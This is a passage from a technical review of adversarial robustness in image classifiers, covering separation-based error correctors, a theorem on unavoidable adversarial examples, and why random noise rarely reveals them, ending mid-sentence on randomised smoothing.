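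The paper tests the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The original network was trained on nine of the classes and labelled 73% of the test images correctly. The corrector used up to 393 internal signals, and in this version the algorithm clustered the correct cases instead of the errors. With ten clusters and 20 directions of variance, it flagged about 70% of the network's errors and about 30% of its correct answers. On 9,000 test images, that is about 1,700 errors and nearly 2,000 correct answers. Such a corrector could select cases for a person to check, but overriding every flagged answer would reject more correct answers than wrong ones.

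The same method added a tenth class, trucks, to the network in 1.3 seconds, while the original training had taken about ten hours. The method used 5,000 images of trucks, so it was not learning from a few examples. Performance stopped improving at about ten clusters. With 300 clusters and 300 directions, performance collapsed because each hyperplane was based on only about 170 images.

Lebedev, Kazantsev and Stasenko (2025) also found side effects in *Error correction in multiclass image classification of facial emotion on unbalanced samples*. They trained networks on six of seven emotions and added a corrector, an ensemble of decision trees rather than a Fisher hyperplane, to recognise the seventh. Depending on the missing emotion, the corrected system kept between 94% and 99.9% of the network's correct answers, averaged over the emotions. In the worst case, the corrector for happiness turned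 12.4% of the correct answers on sad faces into errors.

### Correctors as a defence against attacks

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test separation-based correctors on adversarial inputs. The pedestrian-detection tests used ordinary false alarms, and *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* mentions protection against attacks only as a direction for future work. Arguments for or against using correctors as a defence therefore rely on geometry.

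Suppose a defender has recorded one adversarial example and built a corrector for it. The corrector blocks this example and those close to it, so the attacker has to find another. A formula in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* shows how much room is left. For points spread evenly over the unit sphere, a hyperplane at distance α from the centre cuts off a share of approximately

(1 − α²)^((n−1)/2) / (α√(2π(n − 2))).

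With n = 100 and α = 0.8, one corrector covers about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ of the sphere, and ten billion would together cover less than 10⁻¹³. Because each corrector covers so little of the space, it rarely affects correct cases, but it also rarely catches unrelated errors.

Correction is more promising if adversarial examples share a direction in the internal signals. By the few-shot calculation above, a few recorded attacks could then be enough to catch most others of the same kind. But an attacker who knows w and c can search for an input that the network misclassifies and that keeps (w, x) below c. A small change to the input may be enough, because the corrector's margin applies to internal signals, and a change too small to see in an image can change those signals a lot.

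An attacker may also be able to alter an image so that it produces nearly the same signals inside the classifier as a genuine image of the wrong class. A corrector that blocks the altered image with any useful margin will then block the genuine one too. The theorems show that such close matches are unlikely when errors are random, but they don't rule out matches that an attacker designs.

False alarms also accumulate if a corrector is added after every attack, and *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (2020) acknowledges that correctors could conflict if a system makes too many mistakes.

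Other methods do not depend on a record of earlier attacks. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, try to recover the original label from the adversarial example alone, without preliminary training. Their method has difficulty with some attacks, including those that leave the input far from the decision boundary. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) uses a "local corrector" that smooths a classifier's answers everywhere instead of correcting known errors. This limits the share of inputs close to the decision boundary but requires a classifier that is already almost robust.

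### Dependent and drifting data

Even without an attacker, real data change over time and successive inputs depend on each other. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* partly answers this objection, because its density condition does not require independent or identically distributed points.

Separation works well for limiting side effects, meaning false alarms on inputs the classifier already gets right. Past drift in the recorded correct cases does no harm, and the bound on future false alarms holds even if each new correct input has a different distribution, as long as its density stays within the limit. Near-identical inputs remain a problem, because a corrector that wrongly flags one frame of a video will probably flag the next.

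Correctors do not recognise new kinds of error. If drift produces one, the existing correctors will miss it until someone labels an example and builds another corrector. This delay may be acceptable for occasional false alarms, but less so for attacks, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, take another approach that needs neither high dimension nor a limit on density. Their corrector accepts or rejects the classifier's answer by reducing each case to a single number and comparing it with a threshold. The threshold is set to reject a chosen share of the recorded errors, and a standard inequality bounds how far the probability of rejecting a new error can fall below that share. If the threshold rejects 90% of the recorded errors for a given label,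 the probability of rejecting a new error for that label is guaranteed to be at least 73% with 100 recorded errors and at least 84% with 1,000.

This guarantee requires new cases to be drawn independently from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so it does not cover drift. The density condition in the earlier theorems allows drift, but an attacker who chooses the inputs can violate either assumption.

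## When do the same assumptions make adversarial examples unavoidable?

In high dimension, almost all members of a class that fills a ball lie near the ball's surface, unless their density is very high further in. If a classifier changes its label just outside that surface on every side, a small change is enough to give nearly every member of the class a different label. Tyukin, Higham and Gorban made this precise in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, using a density condition from the separation theorems. Their result applies to any kind of classifier, but it places a strict condition on the decision boundary. They also claim more about what a robust system needs than the theorem proves.

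### The theorem

Let F be a classifier on the n-dimensional unit ball, and let x be a random input with a true label. Choose one label A. Write P(A) for the probability that the true label is A, and p_A for the density of the inputs that truly belong to A. The theorem needs a ball with centre x_A and radius r_A below 1, and a set K of inputs that F labels A. They have to satisfy three conditions:

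1. K lies inside the ball.
2. Every point z on the ball's surface has a differently labelled point nearby, meaning a point y with F(y) ≠ A and ‖y − z‖ ≤ Δ.
3. Inside the ball, p_A is at most C/(r_A^n V_n), which is C times the uniform density on the ball, and a random member of class A lies in K with probability at least ν.

Then, for every s between 0 and r_A, the probability that x has an adversarial example of size at most s + Δ is at least

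P(A) × max{ν − C(1 − s/r_A)^n, 0}.

The quantity ν measures how much of the class the classifier recognises inside the ball. An adversarial example here is any point in the unit ball within the stated distance of x that F labels differently from x.

The density bound in the third condition is the bounded-density form of SmAC, applied to one class inside one ball. Elsewhere the data may have any distribution. Tyukin, Higham and Gorban contrast this local bound with *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), which derives similar conclusions from isoperimetric inequalities but limits the density everywhere.

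### The proof

Inside the ball of radius r_A, draw a smaller ball with the same centre and radius r_A − s, and call it the core. Its volume is (r_A − s)^n V_n. The probability that a member of class A falls in the core is at most this volume times the highest density that the third condition allows:

(r_A − s)^n V_n × C/(r_A^n V_n) = C(1 − s/r_A)^n.

A member of class A lies in K with probability at least ν, so it lies in K but outside the core with probability at least ν − C(1 − s/r_A)^n.

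Take any such x. It lies in the larger ball, by the first condition, and is more than r_A − s from the centre. Moving it straight outwards brings it to a surface point z after a distance of less than s. By the second condition, some y within Δ of z has a label other than A. By the triangle inequality,

‖y − x‖ ≤ ‖y − z‖ + ‖z − x‖ ≤ Δ + s.

Since x is in K, its label is A, so y is an adversarial example for x. Multiplying by P(A), the probability that the input belongs to class A, gives the bound.

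The published proof differs in one step, where it counts every member of class A in the shell between the core and the surface, including members that F does not label A. F may give such a member the same label as the nearby y, in which case y is not an adversarial example for it. Counting only the members in K closes this gap without changing the bound, and ensures that every input counted is correctly classified.

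The 2020 theorem is not a consequence of stochastic separation, because its argument uses no separating hyperplane. However, it shares an estimate with the prototype separation theorem, that the probability of a ball is at most its volume times the highest density. The prototype separation theorem applies this estimate to an excluded ball, and the 2020 theorem applies it to the core, whose points may be safe from attack.

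Dube (2018) had already done the calculation for uniform data in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*. He applied the formula for the volume near a ball's surface to a network that assigns one label throughout a ball of radius R and other labels outside it. A uniform random point in the ball is on average R/(n + 1) from the boundary. The 2020 theorem also covers non-uniform densities, a gap of up to Δ before the label changes, and classifiers that may be wrong on part of the ball.

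The same points can be both separable from each other and vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Suppose that class A is uniform in the 100-dimensional unit ball and that the label changes at the surface (or just inside it, since F is defined only on the unit ball). With α = 0.8, more than two billion members of the class can each be separated from all the others by a hyperplane that tolerates a perturbation of 10% of the point's length. Yet the average distance from a member to the classifier's boundary is about 0.01. Both are possible because the classifier does not use the hyperplanes that separate its training points, so the two margins are distances to different surfaces.

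### What the bound gives in numbers

Let half of all inputs belong to class A, so P(A) = 0.5, and let ν = C = 1, so the class is uniform in its ball and F recognises all of it. For s = 0.05r_A, the bound is

0.5 × (1 − 0.95^n).

This is 0.20 in 10 dimensions and 0.497 in 100. Half of the inputs belong to the class, so in 100 dimensions at least 99.4% of its members have an adversarial example of size 0.05r_A + Δ.

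The bound becomes positive once

n > log(C/ν) / (−log(1 − s/r_A)),

which for small s is roughly (r_A/s) log(C/ν). With C = 1,000 and ν = 0.9, an attack with s = 0.05r_A needs at least 137 dimensions, and one with s = 0.01r_A needs 698. Conversely, the necessary s shrinks as the dimension grows. Since (1 − s/r_A)^n is at most exp(−ns/r_A), a step of 3r_A/n outwards takes at least 95% of a uniform class to the surface. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 3,072 coordinates, that is about 0.1% of r_A.

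These lengths are relative to the ball's radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the diagonal of the cube of all images has length √n, so the radius of a class may also grow like √n. Dube accounts for this growth and finds that the average distance to the boundary still shrinks, but like 1/√n instead of 1/n.

Even if each input is unlikely to have an adversarial example, a system that handles many inputs is likely to receive at least one that does. If the probability for one input is at least p, the probability that at least one of N independent inputs has an adversarial example is at least 1 − (1 − p)^N. If class A accounts for only 1% of inputs, n = 100, and the other constants are as above, then p is 0.0099, and the probability for 500 inputs is at least 99.3%.

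### How much concentration each theorem tolerates

A fixed C stops mattering as n grows. If C grows with n, the outcome depends on how fast C grows relative to how fast the core's volume shrinks. In the table, P(A) = 0.5 and ν = 1 throughout.

| Dimension n | C = 1, s = 0.05r_A | C = 1.02^n, s = 0.05r_A | C = 1.1^n, s = 0.05r_A | C = 1.1^n, s = 0.1r_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.201 | 0.135 | 0 | 0.048 |
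| 50 | 0.462 | 0.396 | 0 | 0.197 |
| 100 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0 | 0.317 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

With C = 1.02^n, the term subtracted from ν is (1.02 × 0.95)^n = 0.969^n, which still tends to zero. With C = 1.1^n it is 1.045^n, which exceeds 1 in every dimension, so the bound is vacuous. Doubling s makes it 0.99^n and restores the bound. In general, if C grows as g^n, the theorem guarantees adversarial examples in high dimension only for

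s > r_A(1 − 1/g).

No proof could lower this threshold under the same conditions. If class A is uniform in a ball of radius r_A/1.1 with the same centre as the larger ball, its density is 1.1^n times the uniform density on the larger ball, and every member is at least 0.09r_A from the larger ball's surface. If F changes its label at that surface, then in any dimension no member has an adversarial example of size 0.05r_A.

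The separation theorem holds for far more concentrated distributions than the vulnerability bound does. With s = 0.05r_A, the vulnerability bound requires the density, relative to the uniform one, to grow at a rate below 1.053^n. The separation theorem's condition r > 1/(2α) allows any rate below (2α)^n, which is 2^n for α = 1 and 1.6^n for α = 0.8. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* allows any exponential rate for linear separability by an unspecified hyperplane.

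In 100 dimensions, this bound is uninformative once C reaches 169. The earlier separation example, also in 100 dimensions, allowed a density three trillion times the uniform density.

Both results make the same form of assumption, but vulnerability needs a much stricter version because the two balls differ in size. An excluded ball with α = 1 has at most half the radius of the ball that contains the data, so its volume is tiny and even a highly concentrated distribution puts little probability in it. The core has 95% of the radius, so the density has to be nearly flat for the core to be unlikely. The two rates coincide at s = r_A/2, but a perturbation of half the radius of the class is not small. For many distributions, separation is therefore guaranteed, while the 2020 theorem gives no information about small attacks.

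### What the second condition demands of the classifier

The second condition depends on the classifier as well as the data. Every point on the surface must be close to a point with a different label, and in high dimension a simple boundary can come very near a ball without meeting this condition.

Suppose class A is uniform in a ball of radius r in 100 dimensions, and F assigns the label A throughout the smallest box around the ball. The boundary touches the ball at 200 points, one on each face of the box. But the points where the box's diagonals meet the ball's surface are 0.9r from the nearest face, so the smallest Δ that satisfies the condition is about 0.9r. Small perturbations do fail to change the label of a typical member of the class, which is about 0.73r from the boundary.

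A classifier that encloses its classes tightly meets the condition much better. For example, if it answers "unknown" to any input outside the ball where it has seen members of the class, Δ is close to zero. In 100 dimensions, a step of 5% of the ball's radius would then be enough to change the answer to "unknown" for 99.4% of a class distributed uniformly in the ball. An attacker could use this to make the system reject inputs it should accept, but not to make it confuse one class with another.

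The condition is about F, so the theorem does not show that adversarial examples are unavoidable for every classifier of the same data. Suppose F gives a label other than A to a point y just outside the ball. If y truly belongs to A, then F is wrong at y, and a better classifier could move its boundary outwards. If y truly belongs to another class, then F is right at y, and every classifier that is accurate there has the same nearby change of label. But in that case the perturbation has changed the true class, unlike in the panda example. Adversarial examples in the usual sense, where the small change does not alter the true class, are therefore unavoidable only given the classifier's boundary, and the theorem does not explain why training would put the boundary there.

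### Does robustness require concentrated data or low dimension?

Tyukin, Higham and Gorban conclude that robustness to adversarial examples requires either concentrated data densities in the system's feature space or a small number of decision variables. The theorem supports part of this. If a classifier has few adversarial examples of size s + Δ, then at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail or its bound must be small. The density may be too concentrated for the third condition, or the dimension may be low. The conclusion leaves out the second condition, which can hold only with a large Δ.

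The theorem can apply without threatening robustness at small scales. Suppose two classes are uniformly distributed in balls of radius 0.1 whose centres are 1 apart, and the boundary is the hyperplane halfway between the centres. In any dimension, every member of either class is at least 0.4 from the boundary, which is four times the radius of its ball. The theorem applies with C = ν = 1 because each class is uniform over its ball, but Δ is 0.6, the distance from the hyperplane to the furthest surface point of either ball. The guaranteed adversarial examples therefore have size 0.6 + s, which is larger than the distance of 0.4 between the boundary and the nearest point of each ball.

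A wide gap between classes is a third way to avoid adversarial examples, whatever the shape of the classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues prove in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that if any two points of different classes are at least 2t apart, some classifier is correct on all the data and keeps its answer under every perturbation smaller than t. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. If an attacker moves a member of one class by less than t, it remains less than t from its own class and more than t from every other. The proof requires no condition on density or dimension, and it works for any measure of distance.

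The original conclusion can be defended by measuring concentration differently. In the example of the two distant balls, the reference could be a ball of radius 0.5 around one centre, which just touches the boundary. The class has density 5^n relative to the uniform density on that ball, so it now counts as highly concentrated. The reason the theorem doesn't apply to this robust classifier therefore depends on the size of the reference ball: the gap is too wide if the ball is small, and the class is too concentrated if it is large.

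Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) avoid this ambiguity in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* by comparing the class with its decision region, the set of all inputs that receive its label. They work in the unit ball and assume that the data stay away from its edge. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − η, a classifier is correct and stays correct under every perturbation of size t. Then, for at least one class, an input from that class has probability at least 1 − η of lying in a set whose volume is at most (1 − t)^n times that of the class's decision region.

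The proof extends the shell argument to regions of any shape. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about the volumes of sums of sets, implies that the points of a region more than t from its boundary fill at most a fraction (1 − t)^n of its volume. For a classifier to be robust, nearly all of some class must lie among those points. With t = 0.05 and n = 100, that class must fit almost entirely into at most 0.6% of its decision region. The two distant balls easily satisfy this condition, since each fills only 2 × 0.1^n of its half of the unit ball.

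So robustness in high dimension requires a class to be concentrated in the sense that the space it occupies is small compared with its decision region. The density need not be peaked within that space, though such a peak is what violating the third condition means when the ball fits the class closely.

Another exception is trivial, but it shows that the conclusion is too broad. A classifier that gives every input the same label has no adversarial examples under the 2020 theorem's definition, for any data in any dimension, because the label never changes. Pal and colleagues give the example of a data set with 95% dogs and 5% cats, where always answering "dog" is correct and robust on 95% of inputs. Their theorem implies very little concentration here because the decision region is the whole domain.

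### Why escaping the bound does not make a classifier robust

The theorem gives a lower bound on vulnerability. When its conditions fail, the bound no longer applies, but the true probability of an adversarial example can still be anything up to 1. A tiny example escapes the theorem in all three ways at once. Let the data consist of two points in the plane, (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1. The dimension is 2, the classes occupy no area, and they lie 2 apart. Now label each input by the sign of

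x₁ + 100x₂.

This classifier is correct on all the data, but its boundary passes within 0.01 of both points. An attacker can cross it by slightly changing the second coordinate, which never varies in the data. Classifying by the sign of x₁ alone is just as accurate and has a margin of 1, so a robust classifier exists, but accuracy on the data gives no reason to prefer it to the first one.

Training can produce the same weakness. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) studies two-layer networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, on data whose intrinsic dimension is below the number of recorded coordinates. It proves that the difference between the two dimensions does not affect accuracy on new data of the same kind, but makes a normally trained network more vulnerable to perturbations that leave the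 set where the data lie. Low intrinsic dimension can therefore make a network vulnerable even though it rules out the density bound that the 2020 theorem needs.

The advice to reduce the number of decision variables has a related difficulty. The theorem measures perturbations in the space on which F acts, which Tyukin, Higham and Gorban allow to be the space of signals in a late layer of a network, but an attacker usually changes the input. Logistic regression decides from a single number, a decision space of dimension 1, yet small shifts in every pixel made the model that told handwritten 3s from 7s fail. Compressing the input to a few variables helps only if a small change to the input can't produce a large change in those variables. Vulnerability in feature space also does not prove vulnerability to altered images, because a small harmful change in a late layer may not correspond to any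 small change in the image.

Concentration alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Pal and colleagues point out that several classes may be concentrated on the same small set, where no classifier could tell them apart. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found image classes so localised that density-based bounds become vacuous and cannot rule out robustness, yet attacks on trained networks became easier as the resolution rose.

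A wide gap guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but not that training will find it. Yang and colleagues construct their classifier using the exact location of each class, but a network is trained on only a finite sample. They found that several standard image collections have gaps wider than the usual attack perturbations, yet networks trained for robustness still did much worse on attacked test images than on attacked training images.

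A classifier that violates only the second condition can also be vulnerable. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows that a flat boundary close to the centre of a ball leaves most of a spread-out class vulnerable to small perturbations, even though the far side of the ball is about a radius from any other label. For this boundary, the smallest Δ that the 2020 theorem permits is far larger than the perturbation needed to change the label of a typical point in the class.

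## Why does random noise fail to reveal adversarial examples?

A perturbation changes a label only if it moves the input across the decision boundary. In high dimension, a random perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary, so it moves the input very little in that direction. Large random noise can therefore leave a classifier's labels unchanged even though a much smaller perturbation, aimed at the boundary, would change nearly all of them. Sutton and colleagues call this the paradox of apparent stability. They prove it for simple models, observe it in trained image classifiers, and conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to look for adversarial examples.

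### One point near a flat boundary

Let x lie at distance m from a flat decision boundary, so that the smallest adversarial perturbation has size m. Add noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius t, with t greater than m. The label changes only if the noisy point lands in the cap that the boundary cuts off the ball of radius t around x. This cap fits inside half a ball of radius √(t² − m²), an estimate that Gorban and Tyukin also used in their 2017 separation theorem. Comparing volumes gives

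P(the label changes) ≤ ½(1 − m²/t²)^(n/2).

With t = 2m, the bound is 12% in 10 dimensions and 3 × 10⁻⁷ in 100. In 100 dimensions, the chance that any of 2,000 noisy copies of x gets a different label is therefore less than 0.06%, although an adversarial perturbation half as long would always change the label.

The component of the noise that points towards the boundary has a standard deviation of about t/√n. Noise therefore crosses the boundary regularly only when t is around m√n or larger. At t = m√n, it crosses about 16% of the time. The value of m√n is 10m for n = 100, 55m for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, and 388m for an image with 150,528 values, a standard input size for larger networks.

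The way the noise is scaled matters much more than its shape. If each coordinate receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the component towards the boundary is also normal with standard deviation σ, and the label changes with probability exactly Φ(−m/σ) in any dimension. The length of this noise is about σ√n, so it grows with n. The bound declines exponentially because the length is held fixed as the dimension rises.

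For the same reason, random noise rarely brings an input back once an attack has pushed it well past a flat boundary, so adding noise to incoming images does not repair attacked ones. An attack that stops exactly at the boundary is easier to undo, because random noise then returns the input to the correct side half the time.

### Two overlapping balls

Sutton and colleagues extend the argument from one point to whole classes by placing each of two equally common classes in its own ball of radius 1. The density of each class is at most C times the uniform density on its ball, which is the bounded-density form of SmAC. The two centres are 2m apart, and the classifier's boundary is the hyperplane halfway between them. The 2020 bound is weak in this case.

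The table gives the three main bounds and their values for m = 0.05, t = 0.1, C = 1 and n = 10,000.

| Event | Bound on its probability | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier labels a random point correctly | at least 1 − (C/2)(1 − m²)^(n/2) | at least 0.999998 |
| Some perturbation of size t makes the label wrong | at least 1 − (C/2)(1 − (t − m)²)^(n/2) | at least 0.999998 |
| Random noise from a ball of radius t makes the label wrong | at most C(1 − m²/(1 + t)²)^(n/2) | at most 0.00003 |

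All three follow from how a ball's volume is distributed. In 10,000 dimensions, the position of a random point along the line through the centres has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so nearly every point is on the correct side of the boundary and between 0.03 and 0.07 from it. A step of 0.1 straight towards the boundary crosses it, but random noise of the same length typically moves the point only about 0.001 in that direction.

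The proof of the third bound uses a distance s. If the classifier mislabels the noisy point, then either the original point was less than s from the boundary (or already beyond it), or the noise moved it more than s towards the boundary. Setting s = mt/(1 + t) gives both cases the same bound, and the value in the table is the sum of the two bounds. This total also covers points that the classifier mislabels without any noise, which account for most of the errors in this example. For uniform balls, a direct calculation gives an error rate of about 2.8 in ten million without noise and 3.2 in ten million with it. Even noise of size 2.5, fifty times m, produces a wrong label only about 3% of the time.

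An attacker who can compute a gradient can easily find an adversarial example. The classifier's score depends only on an input's position along the line through the centres, so the gradient of any increasing loss points along that line, and the attacker only has to find how far to move the input.

One attack also works on many inputs. Suppose a perturbation pushes one member of a class past the boundary by more than s. It then changes the label of another random member of the class with probability at least

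(1 − C(1 − s²/4)^(n/2))².

In the example, this is at least 91% for s = 0.05 and more than 99.99% for s = 0.1. Sutton and colleagues suggest that this explains universal adversarial perturbations, which are single perturbations that fool a network on most images in a collection.

The model explains why attacks and noise of equal size have such different effects, but not why a network changes its answer when the true class stays the same, as in the panda example. If both classes are uniform, a shift of 2m along the line through the centres turns the distribution of one class exactly into that of the other. The attack of size 0.1 in the example therefore changes a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other, so the classifier's new answer is correct.

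### What the extension to curved boundaries assumes

Sutton and colleagues also prove versions of these bounds for curved boundaries and arbitrary data distributions. They assume the boundary is the graph of a continuous function over some hyperplane, so it has exactly one height above or below each point of the hyperplane. The bounds then include data-dependent quantities, such as the probability that the boundary's height at a random input exceeds a given value. They are informative only when the boundary stays close to the hyperplane near most of the data and the data rarely lie far beyond it.

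The bound on random noise also requires that the boundary not be too steep. Let L be the boundary's maximum slope relative to the hyperplane, and let d be the distance from x to the boundary, measured perpendicular to the hyperplane. Noise of length t can move x by up to t parallel to the hyperplane, to where the boundary may be closer by Lt. The noise then has to cover only the remaining d − Lt in the perpendicular direction, so the exponential bound holds only if L is below d/t. For noise ten times as long as d, the slope must be below 0.1.

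The boundaries of networks with ReLU activations consist of flat pieces, and Sutton and colleagues apply the flat-boundary results to them locally. It is easy to overlook that the noise bound holds only if the flat piece extends about as far as the noise reaches. For noise of size 10m, that is ten times the distance from x to the boundary.

### How a margin hides the weakness

Noise does reveal the weakness if typical points lie close enough to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues show this by cutting a unit ball in half and giving each half its own label. They move the halves apart until the flat faces are a distance 2m from each other, and put the boundary midway between them. Points are distributed uniformly in each half.

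In high dimension, most of the volume of a half-ball lies next to its flat face, at distances of order 1/√n. With m = 0, typical points are therefore this close to the boundary, and the distance shrinks as n grows. The component of the noise towards the boundary, of order t/√n, shrinks at the same rate. Their ratio does not depend on n, so neither does the chance of crossing. Treating both distances as normal variables gives a limiting probability of

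arctan(t)/π,

which is 3.2% for t = 0.1 and 25% for t = 1. A few hundred noisy inputs would be enough to expose the problem. Sutton and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound that also stays above zero as n grows, and their simulations show a nearly constant rate.

With a fixed gap, every point is at least m from the boundary, while the component of the noise toward the boundary still shrinks like t/√n. The probability of a changed label is then at most ½(1 − m²/t²)^(n/2). (The published theorem has ¼ in place of ½, but its proof yields ½, and for m = 0 and t = 2 the true limit of 35% exceeds ¼.) For m = 0.05, t = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 10⁻⁶²⁵.

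The classifier with the gap is more robust, since an attacker needs a perturbation of at least 0.05 instead of about 0.01. But it is also the one whose remaining weakness no realistic amount of random testing will find. A test that finds no errors shows that the margin is large compared with t/√n, which in 10,000 dimensions is only 1% of the size of the noise.

### Noise and attacks on trained networks

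To test this on real images, Sutton and colleagues trained a separate convolutional network for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and a selection of German traffic signs. They also used two networks pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

One experiment attacked each correctly classified image along the gradient of the network's error, computed once at the original image. It tried 256 perturbation lengths up to 5, on images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and recorded the shortest that changed the label. For each image where the attack succeeded, it then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball with a radius of 1, 2, 5 or 10 times that length. The random noise counted as successful if any of the 2,000 perturbations changed the label.

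The table gives the results for test images. For the first three collections, the figures are medians over pairs of classes with neighbouring numbers, such as aeroplane and automobile. The last three columns give the share of attackable images that were misclassified after random noise was added.

| Images | Accuracy | Attackable | Noise 2 times the attack | Noise 5 times | Noise 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
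| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.4% |

The attacks on CIFAR-10 were small. Their average Euclidean length was between about 0.35 and 1.5, depending on the pair, and they usually changed no pixel value by more than 0.2. Random noise ten times as long can change single pixel values by more than the full range from black to white. Yet in most cases, none of 2,000 such perturbations changed the label.

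As the theory predicts, noise was least effective on ImageNet, whose images have by far the most dimensions. This is at best weak evidence for the theory, because the ImageNet networks also differ from the others in design, training and number of classes.

Across all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, noise ten times the size of the attack fooled the classifier on a median of 29% of attackable test images, but the figure ranged from 4.7% for deer and horses to 58.8% for dogs and trucks. The images have the same number of dimensions in every pair, so dimension alone can't explain the differences.

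Images that an adversarial attack could get misclassified usually kept their label under most random noise. In one example, 83 of the 2,000 largest random perturbations changed the label of a cat image, and in another, only 4 changed the label of an aeroplane image. Sutton and colleagues infer that the decision boundary comes close to an image in only one or a few directions.

### Why noise succeeded more often than a flat boundary allows

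The experiments agree with the theory in direction, but random noise succeeded far more often than predicted. For n = 3,072 and noise five times the length of the smallest attack, the flat-boundary formula gives a chance below 10⁻²⁴ that any of 2,000 perturbations succeeds. At ten times the length, the chance is at most 0.02%. The observed rates for CIFAR-10 were 2.6% and 41%, respectively.

Random noise sometimes changed a label even when it was no longer than the recorded attack, probably because the recorded attacks were not the smallest possible. This happened for 0.26% of the attackable test images of birds and cats, and 1.8% for one pair of traffic signs. Noise no longer than the smallest attack can never change a label, so the boundary must have been closer to these images than the length of the recorded attack. An attack that follows a single gradient can be longer than necessary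 because the gradient need not point towards the nearest part of a curved boundary. The lengths tested were also about 0.02 apart, so an image only 0.001 from the boundary would get a recorded attack about 20 times as long as necessary.

The results could be explained if the recorded attacks were somewhat longer than the true distance to the boundary. With a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, there is an even chance that at least one of 2,000 random perturbations crosses it when the noise is about 16 times as long as that distance. The CIFAR-10 figures would therefore fit a flat boundary if the recorded attack was at least 1.6 times the true distance for about 41% of the images and at least 3.3 times for 2.6%. Sutton and colleagues did not run a stronger attack that could test this. ImageNet is harder to explain this way, because its attacks would have to be about 11 times the true distance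 for the few images on which noise fooled the classifier.

Curvature could have the same effect. Suppose the boundary is part of a large sphere of radius R, with x inside it at distance m from the surface. Noise of size 10m moves x mostly sideways, and the sphere curves inward there. With R = 50m, about half of such noise crosses the boundary. Even with R = 130m, there is about an even chance that at least one of 2,000 perturbations crosses it, although a sphere that large looks almost flat near x. If the boundary curves away from x instead, noise crosses it even less often than the formula for a flat boundary predicts.

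For a flat boundary, the n in the formula is 3,072, however low the intrinsic dimension of the images. The noise fills all 3,072 coordinates, so its component towards the boundary is about t/√3,072. No single smaller value of n fits the data either. If all images were alike, n would have to be about 1,200 to give the 41% and a little over 400 to give the 2.6%.

Random noise can cross a boundary that curves around x in only a small share of the dimensions. Suppose the boundary surrounds x at distance m within k of the n dimensions and is straight in the others. Noise of size t has a length of about t√(k/n) in those k dimensions, so noise of size 10m will usually cross the boundary once k exceeds n/100, or about 31 dimensions for CIFAR-10. Most noise of that size did not change the label, so the boundary evidently does not surround typical images this closely in even a few dozen dimensions.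 This fits the inference that the boundary comes close in only a few directions.

### Training with noise

If noise rarely moves an image across the boundary, adding noise to the training images should also do little to push the boundary away. Sutton and colleagues tested this on nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They added fresh noise to each training image every time they used it, then evaluated the network on clean images. The table gives averages over the nine pairs for test images, with noise drawn from balls of three sizes.

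| Radius of the training noise | Accuracy | Attackable | Average length of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| 3.2 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0.51 |
| 16 | 88.1% | 93.0% | 0.87 |
| 32 | 84.7% | 90.7% | 0.99 |

Training with noise of any of these sizes did not reduce the share of attackable images. The largest noise reduced accuracy by almost nine percentage points and made successful attacks only slightly longer on average. The smallest noise left accuracy almost unchanged but made successful attacks shorter than they were without noise. Noise drawn from a cube, with about the same average length, had similar effects.

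Even the slight increase at the largest noise level may be an artefact. Sutton and colleagues note that they attacked only correctly classified images. A less accurate network may misclassify the images closest to its boundary, which removes the shortest attacks from the average and so raises it. They conclude that a defence needs adversarial training on worst-case perturbations rather than on random noise.

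### Does this undermine certification with noise?

Some defences use random noise to certify robustness, which means guaranteeing that no perturbation up to a given size will change the label. Sutton and colleagues argue that such methods are inefficient because, near a flat boundary, only an exponentially small share of random perturbations changes the label, so an algorithm would need exponentially many samples to find even one. They infer that reliably detecting or defending against attacks in this way requires computation that grows exponentially with n.

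One of the methods they cite is randomised smoothing, and this criticism largely misses it. Certificates from randomised smoothing apply to a different classifier from the one that receives the noisy inputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. To label x, g adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate and returns the label that f gives most often. If f gives this label with probability at least p, where p is above ½, then g returns the same label for every perturbation of x shorter than

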